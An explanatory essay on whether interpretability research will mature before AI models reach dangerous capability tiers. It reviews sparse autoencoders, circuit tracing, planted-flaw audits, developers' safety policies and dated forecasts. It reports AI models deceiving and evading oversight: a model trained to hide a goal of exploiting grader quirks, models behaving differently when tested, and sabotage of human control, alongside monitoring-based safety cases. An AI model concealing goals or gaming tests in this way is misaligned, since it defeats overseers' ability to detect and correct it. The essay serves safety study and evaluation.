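# Forecasts of interpretability progress compared with the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities

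## The question: two timelines and three depths of understanding

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by what its internal parts represent and compute. Most of it now concerns large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. As these models become more capable, they could do more harm, so several developers and researchers have proposed that the more dangerous a model could be, the better people should understand how it works before anyone trains it further or deploys it.

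The proposal helps only if researchers achieve the understanding it depends on. One timeline tracks progress in interpretability, and the other tracks when models become dangerous enough for the proposal to apply. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei describes a race between the two. He runs Anthropic, which develops Claude, so he influences both.

### Why the weights do not show a model's reasons

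A language model takes in text and produces more of it, one word or word fragment at a time. It converts the text to numbers and passes them through layers of simple arithmetical units called neurons. Each neuron's activity depends on the activity of earlier neurons and on the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over a vast quantity of text until the model predicts that text well. Developers design only this procedure, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

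In ordinary software, a programmer writes the code for a feature, such as tipping the driver in a food-delivery app (Amodei's example), and someone else can find that code. A language model has no such lines of code for what it does. Its developer can print every weight and record the activity of every neuron, but nothing labels what any of those numbers is for. The model also may not work the way a person would. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, a technique from the mathematics of waves. Researchers worked out the network's method only afterwards.

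Asking a model how it reached an answer does not reliably reveal how it did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude adds 36 and 59, one internal path estimates the sum, another works out the last digit, and the two combine. But when a user asks how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic guesses that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations and learned to do arithmetic separately.

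### Features, probes and the Dallas circuit

Early researchers studied single neurons, but most neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy version in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons make only three pairs, but a hundred make 4,950. A researcher who sees only that neuron 1 is firing can't tell whether the concept is "cat" or "chair". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, warn that superposition is still unproven for large language models, because neurons can come to respond to several concepts for other reasons.

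Researchers have therefore moved from neurons to features. A feature is a pattern of internal activity, usually spread over many neurons, that stands for one recognisable concept. A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network trained to split a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. Write *h* for the activity at one point in the model, a list of numbers. The SAE turns *h* into a much longer list *z* and then tries to rebuild *h* from it. In the standard form, training makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over a great many samples of activity:

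‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

Here *D*(*z*) is the rebuilt activity, so the first term measures the error in rebuilding it. The second term adds up the sizes of the entries in *z*, weighted by λ. This penalizes using many entries, so most of them end up at zero. Each remaining entry is a candidate feature, and a person or another AI model names it by looking at the texts that activate it. The name is a guess, and Astral Codex Ten notes that a feature researchers had labelled "God" might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to unrelated text.

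A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect one property, which the researcher has to choose beforehand. Suppose a three-neuron model's average activity on texts about cats is (0.8, 0, 0.35). New activity of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) points in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match), while (0.1, 0.9, 0) does not (0.10). A probe that compares directions in this way needs little compute and is often accurate. But it shows only that the activity contains information about cats, which the model may not use. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

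SAEs and probes are white-box methods, which inspect a model's internals. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes down.

Features become more informative once researchers know how they connect. A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out a step of the model's computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a small circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. When given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It may have memorised the ending from a near-identical sentence in its training text, or it may have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

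To find out which, the researchers trained a relative of the SAE, with 30 million features, to stand in for part of the network, and traced which features activated which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group that pushes the model towards naming a capital. The Texas features and this group together activated the features for answering "Austin". The Dallas features also activated the Austin features directly, so the model was using the shortcut as well.

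These findings described the stand-in, which might have misrepresented the real model, so the researchers intervened in the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They had also found features for California by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they switched these on and suppressed the Texas features, the model answered "Sacramento".

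This is one of the best explanations of a language model so far, and it covers one word of one answer. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Capability tiers and graduated standards

A capability tier is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance by a developer or rule-maker, that triggers stricter requirements. A graduated standard is a rule or policy whose requirements become stricter at higher tiers.

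Suppose a safety standard places a model in Tier 3 if it can break into the network of a well-defended company within a week and without human help. Below Tier 3, the developer only has to run black-box tests of the model's behavior. At Tier 3, the developer may not release the model until an examination of its internals has given good grounds for believing that it has no hidden goal. Requirements vary a good deal among real standards, but the general idea is plausible. Amodei connects his hope for a "brain scan" of models with AI Safety Level 4, one of the tiers in Anthropic's own policy.

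One reason more capable models call for more understanding is that the stakes are higher. A Tier 3 model with a bad goal could do much more damage than a weak model with the same goal. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, compare everyday reliability with the reliability of aviation, which takes far more evidence and rigour to establish. The other reason is that behavioural tests have gaps. Barez and colleagues observe that these tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, and that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. A Tier 3 model is presumably also better at recognising tests than a weak one.

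### What an assessor could conclude at each depth

"Understanding a model" can mean very different things, and much of the disagreement about timelines comes from people meaning different ones. Three depths are worth keeping apart:

- *Partial signal*: internal evidence that adds something to behavioural tests but can miss problems.
- *Reliable detection*: internal tests with a known, high chance of finding most serious problems in a model.
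- *Near-complete account*: an explanation of so much of a model that the absence of a dangerous mechanism can be argued from it.

Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model to have a hidden goal. The model learned to please the automated graders used in AI training by exploiting their known quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The researchers also penalised it for mentioning those quirks, and it then did not reveal its goal when asked. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in the model for the graders' biases. It was active in all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but in only 1 of the same 100 prompts without that format. In one case, where the model tended to add a needless rhyme after a poem, suppressing the bias-related features cut the probability of the rhyme from about 48 to about 12 per cent.

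This gives an assessor impressive but partial evidence, enough to justify holding the model back and investigating. But the researchers knew from the start what the goal was. If they had examined an unfamiliar model and found nothing, they could have concluded very little. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their methods found no problems, that would be only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

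The depth of understanding affects how much a clean test result should reassure an assessor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assessor initially puts the chance of a hidden goal at 10 per cent, and that the test raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless models. If the test catches 30 per cent of hidden goals, finding nothing lowers the estimate to about 7.6 per cent, but if it catches 95 per cent, finding nothing lowers the estimate to about 0.6 per cent. The second test is reliable detection, and a release decision could reasonably rely on it. It is also roughly what Amodei means by a brain scan, which would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems.

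The 95 per cent rate is known only if somebody has measured it, which in practice means trying the test on models whose defects the testers already know about. If a goal that arose by accident in training looks different inside the network from the goals that researchers plant, the measured rate does not apply to it. The assessor can say that the model probably has no hidden goal of the kinds the test has been shown to detect, which is a substantial claim but a weaker one than saying that the model has no hidden goal.

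A near-complete account would support the stronger claim. The assessor could use it to show that none of the model's parts serves a hidden goal, and extend the argument to inputs that nobody has tried. Coverage, the share of a model's parts or behaviour that has a tested explanation, would have to be very high, and the assessor would have to show that the unexplained remainder is too small or too simple to matter. The diagrams in the Dallas study contained "error nodes" for activity the stand-in failed to reproduce, and a suspect model's hidden goal could sit in such nodes.

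### What "in time" means

Understanding comes in time if four conditions hold: a method exists, someone has validated it on cases with known answers, it works on the model in question, and it gives its result before the decision it should inform. Research papers mostly address the first two conditions, and readers of a good paper can easily assume that the other two are also met.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted hidden behaviours and had an automated investigator look for them with various tools. When the models had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing, white-box tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. When the models had learned it from example conversations, the rate was about 34 per cent with or without the tools.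 Some tools that did well in stand-alone tests did not help in a full investigation, because the investigator used them too little or could not separate signal from noise. An assessor examining a real suspect model does not know how the model acquired any hidden goal it may have, and so cannot tell which of these results to expect. Barez and colleagues note that if the developer keeps updating the model after the examination, the findings describe an earlier version.

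Even a sound method can be too slow to inform a release decision. Circuit tracing of the Dallas kind took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic. Suppose an assessor wanted to trace 1,000 short prompts at three hours each. That would take 3,000 hours, or seven and a half weeks for ten people working full time, which is too long if the decision is due in three weeks. If a quarter of the prompts yielded a satisfying picture, the result would be 250 explained answers. Before starting, someone would also have to train a new set of features for the new model, as Lindsey and colleagues did for the one with the hidden goal. They expect the work to get faster, and they report that a trained person can sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes. But current models write out reasoning that runs to thousands of words, and Barrett and colleagues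 describe release decisions as increasingly made under time pressure.

Whether interpretability will be ready depends on how much understanding is required. Today's methods might already satisfy the Tier 3 rule if it required only a partial signal, but the same research could be many years late if the rule required a near-complete account. Amodei argues that the race is not all-or-nothing, since each advance makes problems easier to find. That seems right about the value of the research, but it does not help much with a rule that must either permit or forbid a release. For such a rule, the forecast dates are useful only once the depth and tier are specified.

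Several kinds of evidence bear on the comparison. The standards specify how much understanding each tier requires, and developers and researchers have set dated targets for reaching it. Mapping studies measure coverage. Planted-flaw audits, in which one team hides a defect in a model and other teams try to find it, come closest to measuring detection. Alignment assessments, developers' pre-release studies of whether a model tends to act against its intended goals, show what white-box methods contributed when developers had a real decision to make. Capability trends and forecasts put dates on the tiers. The evidence also includes arguments about whether reliable understanding is attainable at all, and models that compare the two timelines to test whether automated research or slower development could change which comes first.

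## How much understanding the graduated standards ask for

Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger set out the idea of a graduated standard for understanding in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), six months before Anthropic published its first safety policy. Hubinger wanted developers to test both what a model can do and how well they understand it, so that the "understanding requirements become stricter as the model's capabilities increase".

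Hubinger was fairly content with behavioural tests of capability. Training a model on a task pushes it to do the task as well as it can, so a model that hides its ability has to resist the training. Good intentions are much easier to fake, because a model that pretends to share its developers' aims already scores well, and nothing in training pushes it to stop pretending. Hubinger worried that the industry would adopt behavioural tests as its definition of safety, leaving developers little reason to check for deception.

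His alternative was to evaluate how well the developer understood what sort of model it had produced and why. He said explicitly that he was not asking for a standard based on mechanistic interpretability. A developer could also argue from how it had trained the model, provided it understood enough to "catch dangerous failure modes". In a follow-up comment he added that the standard should guarantee worst-case behaviour, rather than average behaviour on a narrow set of inputs. Such a standard requires reliable detection, and at the highest tiers it comes close to requiring a near-complete account of the model, because a worst-case guarantee has to cover inputs that nobody has tried.

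Hubinger admitted that he did not know how a developer could prove such understanding. He considered planted-flaw audits, but thought they mainly measure the quality of the tools, not how well anyone understands a particular model. Developers could also be asked to predict their model's behaviour, but they could do that by training a second, similar model and watching it. He also considered causal scrubbing, which scrambles the internal activity that an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the model still behaves the same way. Someone could pass that test by claiming every part of the model matters, which leaves nothing to scramble. A commenter replied that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was experimenting with a penalty on larger explanations, which would help with this problem but not with all the others.

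Hubinger's most practical suggestion was a fallback rule requiring developers to explain each failure after it happened. An outsider could check that, but the rule helps only while people can recover from the failures.

### Anthropic's first guess at Level 4

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 but offered only "early thoughts" on ASL-4. A model might reach ASL-4 by becoming the main source of national security risk in an area such as biological weapons, by copying itself and surviving in the real world, or by greatly speeding up AI research.

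For such a model, Anthropic guessed that it would need enough progress in "the science of interpretability, alignment training, and model evaluations" to make an "affirmative case" that the model would not strategically undermine Anthropic's safety measures or cause a large catastrophe on its own initiative. This standard calls for reliable detection, with interpretability as one of three contributors. In the announcement that accompanied the policy, Anthropic suggested a more ambitious standard, in which ASL-4 might require interpretability methods that "demonstrate mechanistically" that a model is unlikely to behave in certain catastrophic ways. Anthropic described this as an unsolved research problem. Such a demonstration would need something like a near-complete account of the model's mechanisms, at least of the parts that matter to those behaviours.

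Neither passage bound the company to anything, and Anthropic warned that the final rules for higher levels would probably look quite different from its guesses. It did make a binding pledge to stop scaling up its models or delay their deployment if it could not comply with the safety procedures for a level. Anthropic could revise the policy with its board's approval, and it imagined loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. But as long as the pledge stood, if a level's rules had required interpretability, slow interpretability research would have held back Anthropic's more dangerous models.

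### Misuse tiers and autonomy tiers

The 2023 policy distinguished between the risk that people misuse a model and the risk that a model acts against its designers' intentions. Whether anyone needs to understand the model's internals depends largely on which risk is being addressed.

With misuse, the danger comes from the user, so testers can check a model's safeguards by acting as malicious users. Before deploying an ASL-3 model, Anthropic required that world-class experts try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it. It expected them to spend at least dozens of hours on each topic. It also required security strong enough to stop criminals from stealing the weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes much the same approach to biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Its suggested safeguards include training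 the model to refuse, detecting attempts to trick it, verifying users and closing accounts. An assessor can judge all of these measures without understanding why the model behaves as it does.

Testers can't play the attacker when assessing autonomy risks, because the attacker would be the model. The developer has to support a claim about the model's aims, namely that it would not act against its operators even if it had the chance and believed nobody was watching. The same applies to the AI-research tiers, since a model that does much of a company's research has many opportunities to tamper with its successors.

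The division has exceptions. A model that hid its knowledge of biology during testing would be placed in too low a misuse tier, and its developer would then apply too few safeguards. Hubinger's point about training suggests that developers can usually draw out hidden abilities. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), he again defended behavioural tests for capabilities but argued that alignment probably needs "mechanistic, understanding-based evaluations". If he's right, a forecast that interpretability will be late matters a good deal for the autonomy tiers and much less for biology and cyber.

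### What an interpretability case might look like

In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for ASL-4. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. In each sketch, a hypothetical developer's model has triggered the warning tests for both dangerous capabilities and sabotage, so the developer can no longer argue that the model is too weak to do harm.

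In the interpretability sketch, the developer runs a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool on every layer of the model and looks for features related to deception, secret agendas and harmful plans. A weaker model, too limited to be a deception threat, helps label them. The developer then monitors these features while people use the model. Features of moderate concern, such as deception, trigger a warning to the user. Features of high concern, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, end the session. If high-concern features activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one. The developer never uses the features in training, since that could teach the model to avoid activating them.

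A second technique checks whether a model behaves well only in tests. The researchers look for a feature related to whether the model treats a statement as true. They tell the model that it is talking to a real person and is not being monitored, and strengthen the feature so that the model believes them. Then they repeat the process, but tell the model that it is being tested. If the model behaves the same way both times, it is probably not adjusting its behaviour to the test.

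The central claim is that if concerning reasoning happens consistently enough to cause a bad outcome, it will be "detected with high probability", which is almost word for word the standard of reliable detection. The sketch is designed to require less than a near-complete account, since it does not assume that the features correctly describe the model's computations.

To validate the method, the hypothetical developer tests it on three models that researchers have trained to misbehave. Some of the worrying features have to activate whenever the models misbehave and stay inactive in situations that seem harmless, and switching them off has to stop the misbehaviour. One team then builds models with hidden flaws, and another team tries to detect them.

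If a method succeeds on all three test models, its true success rate could still be as low as 37 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, since 0.37 cubed is about 0.05. Showing a success rate of at least 95 per cent with the same confidence would take 59 successes in a row. Anthropic also lists the realism of the test models as a limitation.

It also notes that a feature for harmful plans might activate whenever the model writes about Voldemort, that the tool might miss the features that matter, and that the features might change meaning during a long conversation. Anthropic concluded that none of the three sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

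The other two sketches also show that Anthropic did not regard interpretability as the only way to make the case. In one, the developer assumes that the model might be malign and limits the damage it could do through monitoring, restricted uses and decoy situations, mostly with black-box methods. In the other, the developer argues that the later stages of training gave the model no incentive to become malign. Developers would probably combine all three approaches in practice, and the more they relied on these two, the less they would need to understand the model.

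By 2025, Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case about misalignment for models that reached one of its AI-research thresholds. That year, Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its existing models. The report was a rough attempt at such a case, and Anthropic called the exercise "uncharted territory for the field".

### DeepMind's stealth level

In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its framework to cover AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. It planned to watch for a basic level of instrumental reasoning, roughly the ability to work out what steps would serve a goal. Seven months later, in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company still called its misalignment levels "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

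The April 2026 version has no separate instrumental reasoning levels. DeepMind moved misalignment into the same category as AI research and introduced a level called Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model reaches this level when its awareness of its circumstances and its ability to get around basic oversight are great enough that, without further safeguards, DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". DeepMind then periodically assesses the risk. It can accept the risk if its safeguards have reduced it enough, or if it judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous.

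That last clause is a claim about the model's aims, and interpretability could help support it. But DeepMind leaves the choice of evidence open, and its example of an extra safeguard at this level is monitoring the model's written reasoning, a black-box method. Of the two higher levels, one covers models that substantially accelerate AI progress and the other covers models that can replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities. At these levels DeepMind requires a safety case and recommends much stronger security, again without specifying any evidence from inside the model. So the framework requires a partial signal at most, and DeepMind could comply with no white-box evidence. The assessments of mitigations also apply to external releases and high-risk internal uses, and DeepMind does not have to complete them before further training.

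It is also hard to tell when a model has reached the stealth level. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a team member at the AI governance research organisation GovAI argues that the level's definition is "notably vague" and that DeepMind has not made clear which tests would show that a model meets it.

### Version 3 and the end of the pause pledge

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards.

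Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), separates what the company would like the whole industry to do from what it will do alone. Anthropic promises to follow its own recommendations if it is in the lead, and to at least match competitors that have strong safety measures. Mowshowitz notes that this does not cover the case where a close competitor has weaker measures, which he considers the most likely one.

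This is the most important change in these texts for comparing the two timelines. Under the 2023 pledge, a lack of scientific understanding could in principle have delayed a dangerous model. Anthropic may now proceed without that understanding, so a forecaster can't assume the policy will delay dangerous capabilities until interpretability catches up.

Version 3.0 replaces further ASLs with four risk categories. Two concern misuse, one covering help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and the other covering help with novel ones that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic addresses these mostly through security and monitoring of use. The third category covers models with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, especially inside AI companies. The fourth covers automated research, which for AI means making two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace in one year.

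For the two autonomy categories, developers must make what Anthropic calls a "strong argument". For sabotage, they must argue that the model will not irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to involve restrictions, code review, monitoring and evidence that the model is not inclined to sabotage. For automated research, the argument must cover any dangerous goals the model may have learned in training. Mowshowitz objects that this still fails to address what he considers the main danger, a rapid, self-reinforcing gain in capability.

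In practice, Anthropic has accepted less than the reliable detection these words might require if read literally. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it said in February 2026 that its existing alignment assessments and monitoring were enough to argue that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from its models at the time was very low. Interpretability contributes to those assessments, but Anthropic has not claimed a known, high detection rate for it there. Version 3 therefore requires a partial signal today, though the same words could require more for a stronger model. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, still consists mainly of industry recommendations, a roadmap and regular Risk Reports.

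### What a forecaster can predict

Neither company's current standard appears to require a measurable depth of mechanistic understanding. A law or another company's policy might, but that would be surprising, since Hubinger's problem of how to measure understanding is still unsolved.

Developers have set numerical thresholds in other rules. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic proposed to test a model's autonomy on practical tasks, such as building a simple computer worm. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and reached the warning threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic set no comparable number for understanding, such as the share of the model that must be explained, a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

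A rule can require a specific result without prescribing a method, for instance by setting a minimum detection rate on flawed models that outsiders have prepared. Hubinger wanted the standard to be neutral between methods because the best ones might change, which is a decent argument for leaving understanding loosely defined. A rule written in 2024 that required sparse autoencoders might have locked in the wrong tool. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong, and that a company can always convince itself if a release matters enough, which is a problem even if the company acts in good faith.

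Whether Anthropic will meet its standard therefore depends mostly on Anthropic's judgement, and it could well do so even if interpretability makes little progress. Anyone forecasting understanding has to supply a threshold. For example, an outside team with three weeks and full access to the weights might have to identify the hidden goals in all 59 test models, with few false alarms on clean ones. AuditBench has 56 models, nearly enough for such a test, but in the results described earlier its automated investigator succeeded less than half the time.

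## Dated targets for interpretability and what became of them

Developers have been more willing to give dates for interpretability than thresholds. In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve a wider problem that included interpretability. In April 2025 Amodei gave one date as a goal for Anthropic and another as a personal bet. In February 2026 Anthropic set a narrower goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, with an October deadline. Dated independent forecasts are rarer. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made ten predictions about a single paper in 2024. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a question about GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

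| Who and when | Wording | Due | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years" | July 2027 | OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 |
| Casper, spring 2024 | Ten predictions about Anthropic's next sparse autoencoder paper | May 2024 | The three he thought likely came true; the seven he thought unlikely did not |
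| Amodei, April 2025 (company goal) | "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 | Start or end of 2027, depending on the reading | Not clearly due yet; apparently neither restated nor withdrawn |
| Amodei, April 2025 (bet) | A true "MRI for AI" "within 5-10 years" | April 2030 to April 2035 | Open |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Use interpretability so that it "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" | 1 October 2026 | Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, with part of the work done |
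| Manifold question | Whether researchers will essentially solve mechanistic interpretability for GPT-2 before 2030 | End of 2029 | Open |

Only Casper's predictions and the Roadmap goal have clearly fallen due, so the track record is thin.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

"Superalignment" was OpenAI's word for getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders, and Jan Leike led the superalignment team, which OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. They wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as able as a human one, and then use large amounts of computing power to have it solve the rest of the problem.

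Such a researcher might itself be untrustworthy, so the team planned to check it with automated searches for bad behaviour and for "problematic internals". OpenAI called the second kind of search automated interpretability. The plan therefore required nearly reliable detection by mid-2027, carried out largely by machines on a model about as capable as the people who built it. But OpenAI set no separate milestone or success rate for interpretability.

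Interpretability research was still at an early stage. In May 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and guessed what the neuron responded to. The researchers then had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activity from that explanation alone, and scored the explanation by how well the prediction matched the actual activity. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI at the time, interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the neurons, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

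Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the Superalignment team they had led and moved its remaining work to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. He then joined Anthropic.

The team lasted only ten of the planned forty-eight months, so its end is little evidence about whether the science could have been done in four years, and this shouldn't be scored as a failed forecast about interpretability. It does show that developers' target dates hold only as long as the company keeps paying for the work. OpenAI has continued some interpretability research since then. However, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which discusses evaluations of its GPT-6.2 models, lists three approaches the company currently invests in, and interpretability isn't among them. The three are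 fixed sets of tests, observation of models in production, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour.

### Ten predictions about one paper

While the Superalignment team was breaking up, Anthropic was preparing *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024). The paper applied sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features, to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Earlier work had applied them to tiny networks.

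Before Anthropic's paper appeared, Casper listed ten results it might report and gave a probability for each. He expected it to show features that looked meaningful to a human reader, changes in the model's behaviour when researchers altered those features, and some evidence that the technique could be useful. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic would use the features to remove a harmful behaviour as well as rival methods could, or to find a flaw that nobody knew about.

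He was right on all ten, in the sense that he had given each actual outcome a probability above 50 per cent. He also scored the paper, adding 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and subtracting *p* for each it did not, where *p* was his probability that it would. If his probabilities were right, the expected total was zero. The actual total was −0.74, because the paper did three of the ten things and he had expected about 3.74.

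Casper judged the outcomes himself, and ten predictions about one paper, made shortly before it came out, are weak evidence about 2027. Still, Anthropic showed that features exist and can be manipulated, but did not show that they work better than other ways of finding and fixing problems. Interpretability would need that advantage to meet the goal that Amodei announced the following year.

### A goal for 2027 and a bet on the 2030s

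Amodei published his essay on 24 April 2025, a month after Anthropic released its circuit-tracing results. Fortune (2025) had compared the circuit-tracing tool to the fMRI scans neuroscientists use, and Amodei made a similar comparison. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

In "The Urgency of Interpretability" (April 2025), Dario Amodei wrote that interpretability could plausibly become a dependable diagnostic tool for highly capable systems, a true "MRI for AI". He said he would "bet strongly" on the field reaching that point within five to ten years on its current trajectory, that is, by sometime between April 2030 and April 2035.

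People have conflated these two statements, and some have turned them into a third. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) reports the goal accurately in its text, but its headline describes a far more ambitious project. Decoding AI would take something like a near-complete account of a model. Anthropic's goal was to detect most problems, which a method might do while leaving most of the model unexplained.

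The goal and the bet probably concern different achievements. They would otherwise be hard to reconcile, since the goal falls at least two years before the near end of the bet. Amodei doesn't spell out the difference, but the goal can be read as covering most problems in the models of 2027, and the bet as covering a dependable instrument for much more capable systems. The bet deserves more weight as a forecast because it is what he expected to happen, while the goal is what Anthropic was working towards. He announced the goal in an essay that also advertised jobs on the company's interpretability team and urged rivals to spend more on the subject.

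Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he worried that researchers might not have even five years. He argued that one or two extra years could decide whether interpretability could work as an "MRI" for AI models in time.

Whether Anthropic has met the 2027 goal depends on several things Amodei left open, including the exact deadline. "By 2027" strictly means before 1 January 2027, which is a few weeks away, but many people use it to mean by the end of that year.

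Nobody has a complete list of the problems in a real model, so nobody can say whether a method has found "most" of them. If Anthropic counted only the problems it eventually learned about, it would leave out the ones that escaped every method, which are the ones that matter most for safety. The share also depends on what counts as one problem. Suppose a model has ten kinds of flaw, and one of them, misreporting the results of its own work, accounts for 80 per cent of all incidents. A method that catches only that flaw would detect most incidents but only one of the ten kinds of flaw.

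The practical way round this is to use models with planted flaws, so that testers know how many there are to find. AuditBench has 56 such models. Even if "most" means only more than half, a team would have to get at least 35 of the 56 right to show with 95 per cent confidence that its true success rate is above half. The automated investigator with white-box tools averaged about 26, even in the more favourable of the two set-ups described earlier. "Reliably" presumably requires a success rate well above half, along with few false alarms on models without planted flaws.

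How much interpretability contributes to an audit's success also matters. In that set-up, the white-box tools added fewer than seven percentage points. If an investigator detected 90 per cent of problems with them and 85 per cent without, a company could truthfully say that an audit using interpretability detects most problems, even though interpretability added only five points. Amodei's wording suggests that interpretability itself should do the detecting.

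A fair test would resemble the one suggested earlier for the safety standards, but it would use current frontier models and report results both with and without white-box methods. Anthropic does not seem to have published a test on that scale. It may still do so, and on the looser reading of the date it has more than a year left.

Amodei conceded that the standard was vague. For the time being, he opposed any law requiring companies to carry out such scans, because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". A company trying to show that it has met its own goal faces the same difficulty.

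Anthropic appears to have neither restated nor withdrawn the 2027 goal. The goal is missing from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists the company's dated public commitments on safety. Anthropic never presented the Roadmap as a complete list of its research ambitions, so the omission doesn't show that it has dropped the goal. But it does mean that nobody at Anthropic has publicly defined the goal, reported progress against it or said who will judge it.

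### The Roadmap goal that came due

The Roadmap had a more modest goal for interpretability, as part of a larger goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution". The constitution is Anthropic's description of the character and principles it wants Claude to have. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals the company has finished or changed, preserves the original text of 19 February 2026. The target date was 1 October.

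Anthropic pledged to run systematic alignment assessments that used both interpretability and other techniques. It aimed for interpretability to provide "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It would also "thoroughly red-team" its alignment arguments, probably by testing whether the assessments caught models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. The company had high confidence in the parts that did not involve interpretability and "moderate confidence" in the parts that did. It warned that applying interpretability to new frontier models might take longer than the time available before their release.

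The Roadmap's goal for October 2026 requires only that white-box methods give a meaningful signal, such as finding one important thing that behavioural tests missed, even if they miss ten others. This is a much lower target than the one Amodei's essay had set for 2027.

On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards, the documents a developer publishes about a new model, included evidence from it. It had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models and published the findings, though "not as extensively as we had intended". It had also checked a sample of its training data against the constitution, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing this routinely.

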